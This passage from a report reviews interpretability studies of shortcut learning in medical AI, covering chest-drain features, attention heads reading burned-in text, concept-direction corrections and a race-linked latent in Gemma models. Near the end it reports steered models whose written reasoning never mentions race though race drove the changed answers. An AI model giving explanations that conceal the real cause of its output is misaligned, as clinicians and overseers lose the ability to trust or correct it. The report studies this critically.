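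Redundancy affects gradients differently. If the copies have strengths of 1.0 and 0.9, the slope is 3.0 for the stronger copy and zero for the weaker one. *A* is then 3.0 for the stronger copy, but removing only that copy lowers the score by 0.3. *A* therefore overestimates the effect of this ablation tenfold, though the auditor can still use it to detect the drain.

Perfect copies are an extreme case. Some language models have backup heads that become active after an ablation, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that these heads seem to compensate only partly, by about 70% in one study. Ablating one of several redundant components will therefore often measurably change the log odds.

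### Tracing a circuit

A single feature is only part of the path from the image to the diagnosis. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed a general method for tracing such paths. They train SAEs at many points in a small language model and treat every latent as a node in a graph. They add error nodes for whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct, so the graph still covers the whole computation.

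The importance of a node *a* is its indirect effect on an output measure *m*:

IE = *m*(*x*, with *a* set to *a*′) − *m*(*x*),

where *x* is the input and *a*′ is either the node's value on a second input or zero. The first-order estimate is ∇ₐ*m* · (*a*′ − *a*), which equals −*A* when *a*′ is zero and *m* is the score. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node. Marks and colleagues found it accurate except in the earliest layers, where it understates the effect, so they used a version of integrated gradients with ten steps.

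They keep the nodes whose effects exceed a threshold, then estimate the effects of the connections between those nodes in a similar way. Path patching can measure the effect of a particular connection exactly, by letting a change in one component reach only one other component. In the hypothetical chest-drain circuit described earlier, path patching could show whether the features for thin bright lines raise the score directly or only through the tube feature.

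To test a finished circuit *C*, Marks and colleagues mean-ablate everything outside it. Its faithfulness is

(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)),

where *M* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. In the toy model, with zeros in place of means, the treated patient has *s* = 1.3 with both features, 0.5 with only the drain and −2.5 with neither. The drain alone has a faithfulness of 3.0/3.8, or 79%. The team also measures the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be close to zero if the circuit is complete. Here it is 21%, the contribution of the pleural line.

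On a grammar task, fewer than 100 SAE nodes explained most of the language model's performance, whereas the same method needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because each SAE error node can contain many features, and removing the error nodes from the model's main pathway severely disrupted the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims in its title that circuits can also be sparse in neurons, so the advantage of SAE latents is still in dispute.

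Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was male and every nurse was female. They inspected each of the circuit's 67 latents and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, such as latents that promote words associated with women. On a balanced test set, worst-group accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Further training on the original biased data raised it to 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data.

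This resembles a hospital archive in which every pneumothorax patient has a drain and no one else does. No case in such an archive shows which cue the model should use, but a doctor could review 67 latents far more easily than a full dictionary. The method would still depend on an SAE that represents the drain and the collapsed lung with separate latents.

### Head L8H10

Researchers can also intervene on whole attention heads, which requires no SAE. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for a head that responds to the text stamped on X-rays. They used ViT-Base/16, a transformer trained on everyday images. It divides each image into 196 patches and has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each of the 144 heads, they measured how the position that summarises the image distributes its attention over the patches.

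Three heads were unusually focused, with an entropy below 3.0, compared with 5.28 for attention spread evenly over 196 patches. Head 10 in layer 8 (L8H10) placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch, and the next-highest figure for any head was 12.4%. On an X-ray with the text "D CLINO" in the top-left corner, L8H10 concentrated on the patch containing the text. The value for this X-ray, the first that the researchers examined, is also 34.6%, so the comparison of heads may rest on one image.

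They then studied L8H10 on 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. For each X-ray, they divided the head's average attention to nine patches in the top-left corner by its average attention to 36 central patches, which stand for the lungs. They classed the 123 images (62%) with a ratio above 2 as affected by the text. The ratio averaged 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the others.

Because the ratio defines the two groups, a large difference between them partly results from the definition. The paper also reports that the groups stay stable for any threshold from 2 to 10, which is better evidence for two distinct kinds of image. The ratio also overstates the corner's dominance. In affected images, a corner patch received 1.64% of the attention on average, or about 15% for all nine together. The ratio is high because the lung patches received even less.

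Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute the split to text, but they do not report how many images have text in that corner. Affected images had more contrast there but not more edges, although text should increase both.

To test whether text draws the head's attention, the pair first covered the corner with a uniform grey square. Attention to the lungs rose, but so did attention to the corner, apparently because the square itself stood out. When they instead used inpainting to fill the corner with realistic texture, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold on average in affected images and stayed about the same (0.99-fold) in the others.

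This is good evidence that the contents of the corner influence the head. It is weaker evidence that text specifically does, because inpainting removes anything in the corner. The comparison between groups is also flawed, because images entered the affected group for having high corner attention relative to their lung attention, so almost any disruption of the corner would tend to move them back towards the average.

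The pair repeated the analysis on CXR14 and on two other transformers, choosing the most suspicious head in each.

| Network and images | Head | Affected images | Mean ratio, affected | Mean ratio, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base/16, COVID-19 collection | L8H10 | 62% | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| ViT-Base/16, CXR14 | L8H10 | 79% | 34.9 | 0.92 |
| DeiT-Base, COVID-19 collection | L9H2 | 88% | 11.8 | 1.11 |
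| ViT-Large/16, COVID-19 collection | L8H8 | 80% | 16.2 | 0.53 |

Corner attention is evidently not specific to one network or one set of X-rays. But a network trained only on everyday images does not make diagnoses, so an attention head inside it cannot yet be part of a diagnostic shortcut. The head could become part of one if training on X-rays led the network to use the head's output.

The fine-tuning experiments do little to show whether this happens. In the first, the pair trained only the last two layers, and the share of affected images fell from 61.5% to 61.0%. Layer 8 comes before those layers, so this training could not have changed L8H10. In the second, they trained all 12 layers for 15 epochs on 200 images. The share rose to 62.5%, and 121 of the 123 images affected before training remained affected.

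Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that full fine-tuning may have entrenched the shortcut. But the rise amounts to two images, and the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. They think corner attention persisted because text and disease were correlated in the training data, but they do not measure that correlation. It may instead have persisted because training on only 200 images changed the head very little.

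### Redundant or unused?

The pair tested whether a diagnosis depends on L8H10 by removing the head from two existing X-ray classifiers based on the same kind of transformer. One assigns X-rays to five classes and the other detects pneumonia. In the five-class model, they also removed all three focused heads (L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3) together. The table shows how often the predicted label changed.

| Classifier | Heads removed | All images | Affected images | Other images | *p* for the group difference |
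|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class | L8H10 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Five-class | L8H10, L7H2, L9H3 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia | L8H10 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |

Removing L8H10 did not change the classifiers' outputs more on the affected images than on the others, as it should have if the classifiers used it to read text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the text signal is redundant, carried by many other components, and that output tests therefore cannot detect it. The toy model with two copies of the drain feature shows that redundancy can produce such a null result, but a model that ignores the text would also produce one.

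The pair argue that removing three heads rules out the possibility that the signal is weak or unimportant. But they chose L7H2 and L9H3 for these heads' focused attention and do not show that either one attends to the corner. Each places at most about 9% of its attention on any one patch, and both attend to much closer patches on average than L8H10 does. Removing them may have disrupted unrelated computations, which would explain why more labels changed in both groups.

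A head can also attend strongly to a patch without passing on much information. Its output is Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the attention to patch *i* and *v*ᵢ is the information the head copies from that patch. The study measured *a*ᵢ. If *v*ᵢ is small, or if later layers don't use it, heavy attention to the corner will have little effect on the diagnosis.

Vision transformers can attend to patches that carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, says these "sinks" tend to form in uniform background near the edges of images. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that other patches can take over when the original sinks disappear, so a shift in attention after inpainting would not rule out a sink. A sink is less likely here because the affected corners had more contrast and only one head focused on the corner so strongly, whereas sinks usually attract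 attention from across the network. The study does not test whether the corner was a sink.

The ablation may also have been too insensitive to detect a real effect. Removing L8H10 from the five-class model changed six labels among 123 affected images and four among the other 77. With so few changes, the data are compatible with a difference of about six percentage points between the two groups in either direction. The pair report a small average change in confidence, but they do not compare L8H10 with randomly chosen heads or report whether it still attends to the corner in either classifier. The five-class model also learned from CheXpert, whose hospital may use different text from that in the COVID-19 collection, so the model could depend on the stamps it saw in training and still ignore "D CLINO".

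### Text heads that change the diagnosis

Studies of CLIP provide stronger evidence. CLIP learns from captions, and a word written in an image can override what the image shows. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for this effect by placing text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measuring how much of each head's attention fell there. They then removed the top-ranked heads one by one, keeping a removal only if it improved accuracy on images with misleading text and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. The resulting circuits contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

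The team also controlled the attention of these heads directly, fixing the share that each head gave to the summary position and scaling its attention to the image patches to fill the remainder. The more attention the patches received, the more misleading text influenced the prediction. This shows that the attention of these heads affects the prediction, which has not been shown for L8H10.

Hufe and colleagues repeated the procedure on WhyLesionCLIP, a model for diagnosing skin lesions. Adding misleading diagnostic labels to the images reduced its accuracy by up to 22.1%, and ablating the text heads recovered up to 19.3%. The team selected the heads partly for this effect, so some improvement on the dataset used for selection is unsurprising. The added labels also named a diagnosis, so they were a much more direct cue than a hospital's stamp. Still, the experiment shows that ablating a limited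 set of heads can reveal a medical model's dependence on text.

Two later papers make such heads easier to find. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) locates them without labels and checks the result by moving their attention away from the image patches. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that ablating text circuits or reweighting their attention helps CLIP recognise objects in images with misleading text.

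### The experiment that would decide

To separate redundancy from non-use in the L8H10 study, a researcher can erase the text from each X-ray and measure the change in the classifier's log odds, then inpaint another part of the image as a control. If erasing the text does not change the log odds, the classifier does not depend on it, and there is no need to consider redundancy. If the log odds do change, the researcher can copy L8H10's output from the run on the erased image into the run on the original, then repeat this with increasingly large groups of heads. Redundancy would be the better explanation if single heads had little effect but a group reproduced most of the change.

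Muhumuza and Kalenzi had the inpainted images and both classifiers, but they do not report testing whether removing the text changes the diagnosis. That is the behavioural test most likely to find the problem, so their claim that behavioural testing cannot find it is unsupported.

The limitations they acknowledge include the small fine-tuning set and a definition of the corner that suits only some datasets. They propose a different experiment as the definitive one, in which models are fine-tuned on two datasets of equal size, one with consistent text and one with no text. This would show whether consistent text strengthens the head's attention to the corner. To show that the diagnosis depends on the text, researchers would also have to erase or swap the text and record the predictions. If the text in the first dataset predicted the diagnosis closely enough, a model fine-tuned on that dataset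 would probably rely on the text. Removing L8H10 from that model would show whether the ablation can detect such reliance at all.

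## What have feature-level studies of medical images found?

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested whether a model's internal features can expose a chest-drain shortcut that nobody has labelled. They chose 1,152 training X-rays from CheXpert, one per patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

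The team ran these X-rays through a frozen copy of RAD-DINO, averaged its output into 768 numbers per image, and trained a linear classifier on those numbers. They tested it on patients with all four combinations of drain and diagnosis. Accuracy in the worst of these four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced data.

### Surfacing the drain

The team trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on RAD-DINO's output, allowing 64 to be active at a time. They recorded each latent's peak activation in every training image and kept the 120 latents that best separated patients with a pneumothorax from the others. In this set, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, and no other patient did. A good drain latent would therefore separate the two classes as well as a good pneumothorax latent, so someone still had to tell the two kinds apart.

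The team gave this job to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. For each latent, the model received the five X-rays that activated the latent most strongly, with the active patches highlighted, and returned a score from 0 to 10. One prompt asked about tubes and the other about spurious cues in general. In the tube prompt, the team told the model that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain. The general prompt didn't mention drains. The team kept latents that scored at least 8, which left 24 from the tube prompt and 38 from the general one, with 18 on both lists.

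Latent 216, which both prompts flagged, marked a drain crossing the chest. The general prompt also flagged latents for ECG leads (the wires that record the heartbeat), text burned into the top of the image, and a black strip along the bottom edge. All of these helped to separate the two classes. This is plausible because patients with drains are often ill enough to need heart monitoring and a bedside X-ray, and the burned-in text included the word "portable".

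The general prompt gave medical devices, image borders, burned-in text and patient positioning as examples of spurious cues, which pointed the language model to those categories. But the SAE had isolated these cues without labels for them, and the language model received no drain labels either. An auditor who read the list would have learned about several possible shortcuts at once.

### Penalising what the latents mark

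The researchers then used the flagged latents to correct the classifier. They took 600 further training X-rays and scored each by how strongly it activated the flagged latents. Within each diagnosis, they averaged the activations of the 40% of images with the highest scores and of the 40% with the lowest. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction *v* for the suspected shortcut. They could add directions for other differences between the high-scoring and low-scoring images, such as the side or angle of the drain.

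They retrained the classifier with an extra term in its loss:

loss = classification error + λ × (average of *ν*²),

where *ν* measures how much the diagnostic score depends on the direction *v*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version, *ν* is the slope of the score along *v*. For a linear classifier with weights *w*, this slope is *w*·*v*, so the extra term is λ(*w*·*v*)².

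The two toy models from the start of the report show how the penalty can separate models that have the same usual loss. The drain-reading model had the weights (4, 0) and the lung-reading model had (0, 4). In a training set where drains and collapsed lungs always coincide, every sick patient has the activation (1, 1) and everyone else has (0, 0). The two models therefore give identical scores for each patient, so their usual loss is the same. With *v* = (1, 0), the penalty is 16λ for the drain-reading model and zero for the lung-reading one.

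On the real X-rays, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the worst-group accuracy of balanced training, using either list of latents. When the team built a direction from drain labels instead of flagged latents, both the penalties and older methods that delete that direction from the activations closed most of the gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the flagged features than for the penalty as a correction method.

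### Twenty-five patients per group

The test set contained 100 patients, 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* patients is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 9 points for the 33.3% accuracy and 10 points for the 56.0% accuracy. The team averaged over three training runs, but this does not remove the uncertainty because every run used the same test patients.

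The 23-point gap would have a standard error of about 14 points if the two figures came from separate patients. Both classifiers were tested on the same patients, which probably makes the comparison more precise. Still, the small margins by which some corrected classifiers beat balanced training could easily be noise. They also reflect an unequal comparison, because the direction from drain labels had one dimension and those from the flagged latents had up to eight. Adding dimensions also helped when drain labels were used.

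The target was low, because even the classifier trained on balanced data got almost half of its worst group wrong, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Matching it shows that the correction removed a handicap, but doesn't show that the corrected classifier could diagnose a pneumothorax reliably.

The correction also used drain labels twice. The team first needed them to assemble the 600 X-rays used to build the direction, which came from 150 patients in each of the four groups, including patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, whom the main training set lacked. They then used the labels to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions, based on worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, 25 per group. A hospital without drain labels could repeat the search for suspicious latents but not this version of the correction. The labels came from an automatic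 detector, so some patients may have been in the wrong group.

### Finding an artefact, labelling it, correcting it

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used a longer version of the same procedure. They looked for unusual patterns in how a model reached its diagnoses, had people decide which were artefacts, labelled the affected images, corrected the model and tested it again. They did this on four public datasets, after planting another cue in one class of each.

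| Dataset | Task | Cues already present | Planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight types of lesion, including melanoma | Plasters, rulers, skin markings | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, 10,662 endoscopy images | Disease or no disease | Insertion tube | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert, 28,878 X-rays | Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
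| PTB-XL, 21,837 ECG recordings | 23 heart conditions | – | One second of constant signal in 50% of cases with a thickened left ventricle |

The models trained on the images were two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer. The model used for the ECG recordings was a one-dimensional convolutional network.

The team first divides each diagnostic score among the channels of an intermediate layer, as in concept relevance propagation. This gives each image a profile of how much each channel contributed to its diagnosis. Images with similar profiles form clusters, and a cluster that stands apart may consist of images that the model diagnoses in an unusual way. The team can also compare the channels to find any that contribute in an unusual pattern.

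In the ResNet50 trained on skin images, clustering ordinary heat maps revealed the black circle, which is always in the same place, but not rulers, which can lie anywhere in the image. Clustering the channel profiles grouped the ruler images together, and comparing channels revealed rulers, white hairs and a bluish tint.

The search for outliers could miss a cue that was too common. The planted ECG signal was present in half of the affected class, and these recordings formed a coherent cluster that did not stand apart from the rest. Pahde and colleagues found it with another method, which describes each class by several typical profiles. Extra brightness in the X-rays was hard to recognise by comparing channels but easy to find by clustering images. The team reports detecting every cue it considered, but it already knew what the cues were. An auditor without that knowledge might have stopped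 after trying one method. An unusual cluster can also reflect valid medical evidence that the model rarely needs, so the team has experts inspect each one.

### Better labels from a direction

A cluster of suspicious images provides only a few examples of the artefact. To find more, the team fits a concept activation vector *c* to these examples and scores every other image by *c*·*h*, where *h* is the image's activation. People check the images with the highest scores and correct the labels, and the team refits the vector. People inspect far fewer images this way than if they went through the whole archive in random order.

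These vectors generally ranked the affected images better than the best single channel did. Vectors from late layers, but not early ones, could detect pacemakers. Some of the highest-scoring images contained a ruler or pacemaker that annotators had not labelled. Finding these missed labels could help studies such as the one on MedCLIP, where unreliable drain labels weakened the conclusions.

The team recommends a different direction for the correction. It is the covariance between the activations and the artefact label, divided by the variance of the label. If a share *p* of the images contains the artefact, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀), where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average activations with and without it. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the direction is *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, the same difference between averages that Goodfire's researchers use.

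### What the corrections recovered

Before any correction, adding the planted circle to every test image reduced VGG16's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.25, ResNet50's from 0.87 to 0.28, and the transformer's from 0.81 to 0.27. It also raised the share of non-melanoma lesions that ResNet50 misdiagnosed as melanoma from 2% to 85%. The circle had appeared in only a fifth of the melanoma images used for training, but in no images of any other class.

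One way to correct a model without retraining it is to replace each activation's component along the artefact's direction with its average value for unaffected images. The team compared applying this correction to every image with applying it only to images that met a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact. The table gives the accuracy of the corrected ResNet50 models.

| Images and planted cue | Clean images, all corrected | Clean images, selective correction | Images with cue, selective correction |
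|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, black circle | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Endoscopy, timestamp | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chest X-ray, brightness | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Correcting every image reduced accuracy on clean images, probably because the direction for the artefact also encoded some valid information. Correcting only selected images avoided most of this loss. On skin images, it recovered just over half of the accuracy lost because of the circle, so either the direction captured only part of the cue or the selection missed some affected images.

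Another correction retrains the model with a penalty on the slope of its score along the artefact's direction, much like the simplest Goodfire penalty. It kept clean accuracy at 0.86, 0.97 and 0.82 on the three image datasets. The team reports that it also brought the TCAV score to within 0.07 of the neutral value of 0.5. The TCAV result is weak evidence by itself, because the penalty trains the model to lose the sensitivity that TCAV measures. Accuracy on images that contain the artefact is a more independent test.

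All these figures concern cues that the team planted. They show that the procedure can reduce a model's reliance on an artificial timestamp. A pacemaker is harder to correct for because patients with heart disease are more likely to need one, and the model's direction for a pacemaker may overlap with its direction for an enlarged heart.

### Background latents in mammograms

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) looked for confounders in Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and radiology reports. The study used about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients and an SAE with 16,384 latents. It examined classifiers for masses and for suspicious calcifications, small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer.

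Nakka ranked the latents by their average activation in images with the finding and in images without it. Keeping only the top ten for each class almost restored the original AUROC in several cases, and removing more than ten made it fall sharply. A small group of latents therefore carried most of the information the classifiers used. One of the highest-ranked latents, 15699, responded to the background. It was active in patients with and without calcifications, both before and after Nakka fine-tuned the model. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on confounding features.

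But a latent that is equally active in both classes cannot help to distinguish them. If it has a strength of 1 in every patient and a weight of 2 in the classifier, it adds 2 to every score, which leaves the ranking of patients and the AUROC unchanged. Ranking latents by average activation tends to select such latents because they are active in so many images. Establishing that latent 15699 reflects a shortcut would require showing that it varies with something linked to the diagnosis, and that removing it alone changes which patients the model flags. Nakka removed latents in groups, so the effect of removing only this one is unknown.

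The study also compared the regions where each latent was active with boxes that mark the findings. After fine-tuning, three of the ten highest-ranked latents for masses scored zero for overlap, and the best scored 0.316 on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap. This suggests that some latents respond to other parts of the image. Those latents could still be medically relevant, since tissue around a mass can carry information about it.

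From the example images, Nakka concluded that the calcification latents matched the marked regions better than the mass latents did, but the average overlap score was lower for calcifications (0.11) than for masses (0.17). Calcifications can be tiny, which makes high overlap with a box hard to achieve, so the scores may understate how well the calcification latents locate them.

### Muting latents that follow a known artefact

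An auditor who has some labels for an artefact can look for the latents that track it without interpreting the whole dictionary. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, record each latent's strength on a set of labelled images and correlate it with the artefact's presence. They set the latents with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the activation from the rest, and pass it to the original classifier. Neither the network nor its classifier needs retraining.

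They tested this on skin images in which 50% of the benign lesions but 0.5% of the malignant ones appeared with a coloured bandage. The worst group was malignant lesions with bandages, which a model could misclassify as benign. The table compares muting 1% of the latents with retraining the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of images.

| Network | Labelled images per group | Worst-group accuracy, uncorrected | Latents muted | Last layer retrained |
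|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 25 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| ResNet50 | 200 | 33.5% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| AlexNet | 25 | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| AlexNet | 200 | 38.6% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

With 25 labelled images per group, muting helped both networks more than retraining did. With 200, retraining helped almost as much as muting on ResNet50 and more than muting on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, possibly because the SAE separated the bandage from the lesion less cleanly in AlexNet. The team reports variation of 0.3 points or less between training runs on ResNet50, but each group had only 100 test images, so a figure near 75% has a standard error of about four points.

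The method also worked on ResNet50 when the team used only benign images, with and without bandages, and worst-group accuracy was 74.3%. This is useful for hospitals because images of malignant lesions with bandages may be too rare to collect. Using only benign images also keeps the bandage separate from the diagnosis, as the balanced probes described earlier do.

On bird photographs, where the background was the shortcut, accuracy stayed roughly level until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of ResNet50's latents. They see this as a sign that the SAE separates shortcut features from useful ones. Because very different selections of latents gave similar results, the improvement is weak evidence of which latents carried the shortcut.

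### Corrections on scarce data

The methods above work best with well-labelled groups, which medical archives rarely provide. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five corrections under harder conditions. Two of its datasets are medical. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast-cancer metastases, and the shortcut is the difference in colour between images from two hospitals. The other contains images of ovarian follicles, and the model has to judge the follicles' maturity but can use their size as a shortcut.

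The study used 800 training and 200 validation images from Camelyon17. In the symmetric version, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. In the asymmetric version, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the cancerous ones came from one. Each rare group had eight training and two validation images. On the symmetric version, the uncorrected network reached 99.0% accuracy in validation but only 55.3% on a balanced test set.

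Two of the five corrections do not use internal features. One retrains the last layer on balanced data, and the other gives more weight to groups where the model does badly. Two more use a direction that represents the cue. One projects it out of the activations, and the other penalises the model's sensitivity to it. The fifth generates counterfactual images that change the model's diagnosis. A teacher then selects those whose true diagnosis has not changed, and the model trains on them with the original label. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the first four methods received the true group labels.

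| Correction | Camelyon17, symmetric | Camelyon17, asymmetric | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 42.1% | 48.1% |
| Last layer retrained | 23.0% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Poor groups weighted | 53.9% | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| Direction projected out | 62.6% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Sensitivity penalised | 68.7% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Counterfactuals added | 45.9% | 36.2% | 66.7% |

Across all its datasets, including faces and artificial images, the study found that explanation-based methods generally did better and that counterfactuals were the most consistent, but the medical results are less clear. Counterfactuals lowered worst-group accuracy on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where weighting the groups worked best. On the follicle images, four methods had identical worst-group accuracy, and the test set contained only about 150 images, so small differences there mean little.

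Counterfactuals also required a teacher that could recognise the correct diagnosis. The study used a second network trained on balanced data. In a hospital, a doctor would have to do this instead, making up to 4,000 judgements for 1,000 images with four counterfactuals each.

The study then replaced the true group labels with labels from an automatic search that clusters heat maps or channel profiles, similar to the one Pahde and colleagues use. The search did not produce usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions, including the symmetric version of Camelyon17, where the shortcut was strongest. For the follicles, penalising the model's sensitivity raised the average accuracy of the four groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels. With automatic labels, it lowered the average to 68.8%, so a poor detection step can make a model worse.

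Choosing the settings was also unreliable. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single image can determine which version of a correction looks best.

### When a repair confirms a shortcut

Repairing a model can test whether it relied on a detected shortcut, if the auditor predicts in advance which patients the repair will affect. If a model relies on drains to make a diagnosis, correcting for the drain feature should reduce false alarms in patients who have a drain but not the condition, and help the model detect the condition in untreated patients, who have no drain. Accuracy should improve little or fall somewhat for patients who have both a drain and the condition, or neither. An equal improvement in every group would suggest another cause, such as better training in general.

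Better worst-group accuracy is not enough to identify the feature responsible, because retraining the last layer on balanced data can raise it without anyone looking inside the model. As with ablation, the auditor needs to compare the results with those for other latents, here matched for number, activity and how well they separate the diagnoses. In the Goodfire experiment, this comparison would help show whether the gain came from the drain latents, the other flagged cues or removing any eight informative directions.

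A failed repair, however, does not show that the model is free of the shortcut. In the earlier example with a pleural line and a drain, removing the drain feature left the untreated patient's probability at 0.29. Predictions for healthy patients with drains improve, with their probability falling from 0.62 to 0.08, but worst-group accuracy stays at zero if the untreated patients all resemble this one. The auditor had identified the right shortcut, but the model would also need to give the lung more weight.

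A penalised cue may stay encoded in another form, so the auditor should not measure a correction's success only along the direction it targeted. Editing the images, as DeGrave and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues did, tests the model without relying on that direction. If the correction worked, adding a realistic drain to an X-ray should change the model's diagnosis much less than it did before.

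## What have studies of clinical text and patient records found?

Shortcuts in clinical text are easier to test without examining the model's internals than shortcuts in images. Erasing a chest drain from an X-ray takes an inpainting network, but anyone can delete a phrase from a discharge note, or change the patient's stated race, without changing the rest of the note. Users can also tell a language model to ignore a cue, or ask it to explain its answer. Methods that examine the model's internals have to improve on these simple checks.

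### A latent that predicts race

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tested whether SAEs can show when a language model relies on a patient's race. They studied two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and used existing SAEs with about 16,000 latents at the middle layer of each. They took discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital.

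The latents' existing descriptions were unreliable for medical text. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, describes one as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In discharge notes, this latent activated on heart valve replacements and tube changes. Another, supposedly about highway development, activated on "bypass" and other terms related to blood flow. An auditor who searched the original descriptions for medical procedures would have missed both. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write a new description of each latent from ten passages in the notes that activated it strongly and ten that did not activate it.

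To find latents linked to race, they took one note per adult patient whose record gave their race as Black or White. They recorded each latent's highest activation in the note and fitted a linear probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In both models, the latent with the largest weight responded to the term "African-American". That latent alone predicted which patients were Black with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

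Ahsan and Wallace argue that the task takes more than looking for explicit mentions of race, because only 4.3% of the notes contain one. But such mentions could account for much of the score. In an extreme case where one patient in ten is Black and every mention concerns a Black patient, 43% of the Black patients' notes would mention race. A detector of those mentions would rank 43% of pairs correctly and tie on the other 57%, for an AUROC of 0.43 + 0.57/2 = 0.715.

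The passages that activated the latent are more informative than its AUROC. Some concerned preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common in Black patients. Others concerned incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine use. Ahsan and Wallace had searched for race, but not for incarceration or cocaine use, and the passages gave them specific biases to test. They also found a latent with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model.

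### Steering the latent

The latent responded to mentions of violence, so the researchers tested whether strengthening it would make the models predict violence by patients. They gave each model 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked it to state the patient's race and whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and to give its reasoning. They then repeated the test while steering this latent, and again while steering a latent for White patients.

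| Model | Latent steered | Change in the share of "Yes" answers | Share of outputs that state the steered race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Black | +0.51 | 1.00 |
| 2 billion parameters | White | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| 9 billion parameters | Black | +0.80 | 0.78 |
| 9 billion parameters | White | +0.09 | 1.00 |

The latent clearly affects the answers, but the experiment isolates race less precisely than claimed. The latent responds to gunshot wounds and prison as well as to "African-American", so strengthening it may have led the model to answer as if the patient had a violent history. Adding "African-American" to the same 500 summaries would distinguish the effect of race from that of a violent history. If the answers hardly changed, the increase would have come mainly from the latent's other content.

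The comparison with White patients is also uneven. Latents for "white" in the middle layers responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so Ahsan and Wallace had to use a White latent from later layers, where an intervention has fewer remaining steps to influence. In the larger model, they set the steering factor to 0.9 for the White latent and 0.06 for the Black one.

They chose these factors on 100 other summaries by dividing the share of "Yes" answers by a measure of how unnatural the text had become. This favours factors that produce the most "Yes" answers without garbling the output. The increases of 0.51 and 0.80 therefore show how much the latent can change the models' answers, and a mention of race in a real note may have a much smaller effect.

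The models never gave race as a factor in their written reasoning. Ahsan and Wallace searched it for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one example, the smaller model first answered that the patient's race was not mentioned and the patient was not at risk. After steering, it gave the race as African American, answered "Yes", and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. Only the latent differed between the two runs, so the stated reasons left out the cause of the new answer.

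The models were told to give the answer before the reasoning, so they were justifying an answer they had already given. Reasoning written before the answer might mention race more often. Still, a doctor who read these explanations would have had no warning that race had played a part.

### From invented patients to real notes

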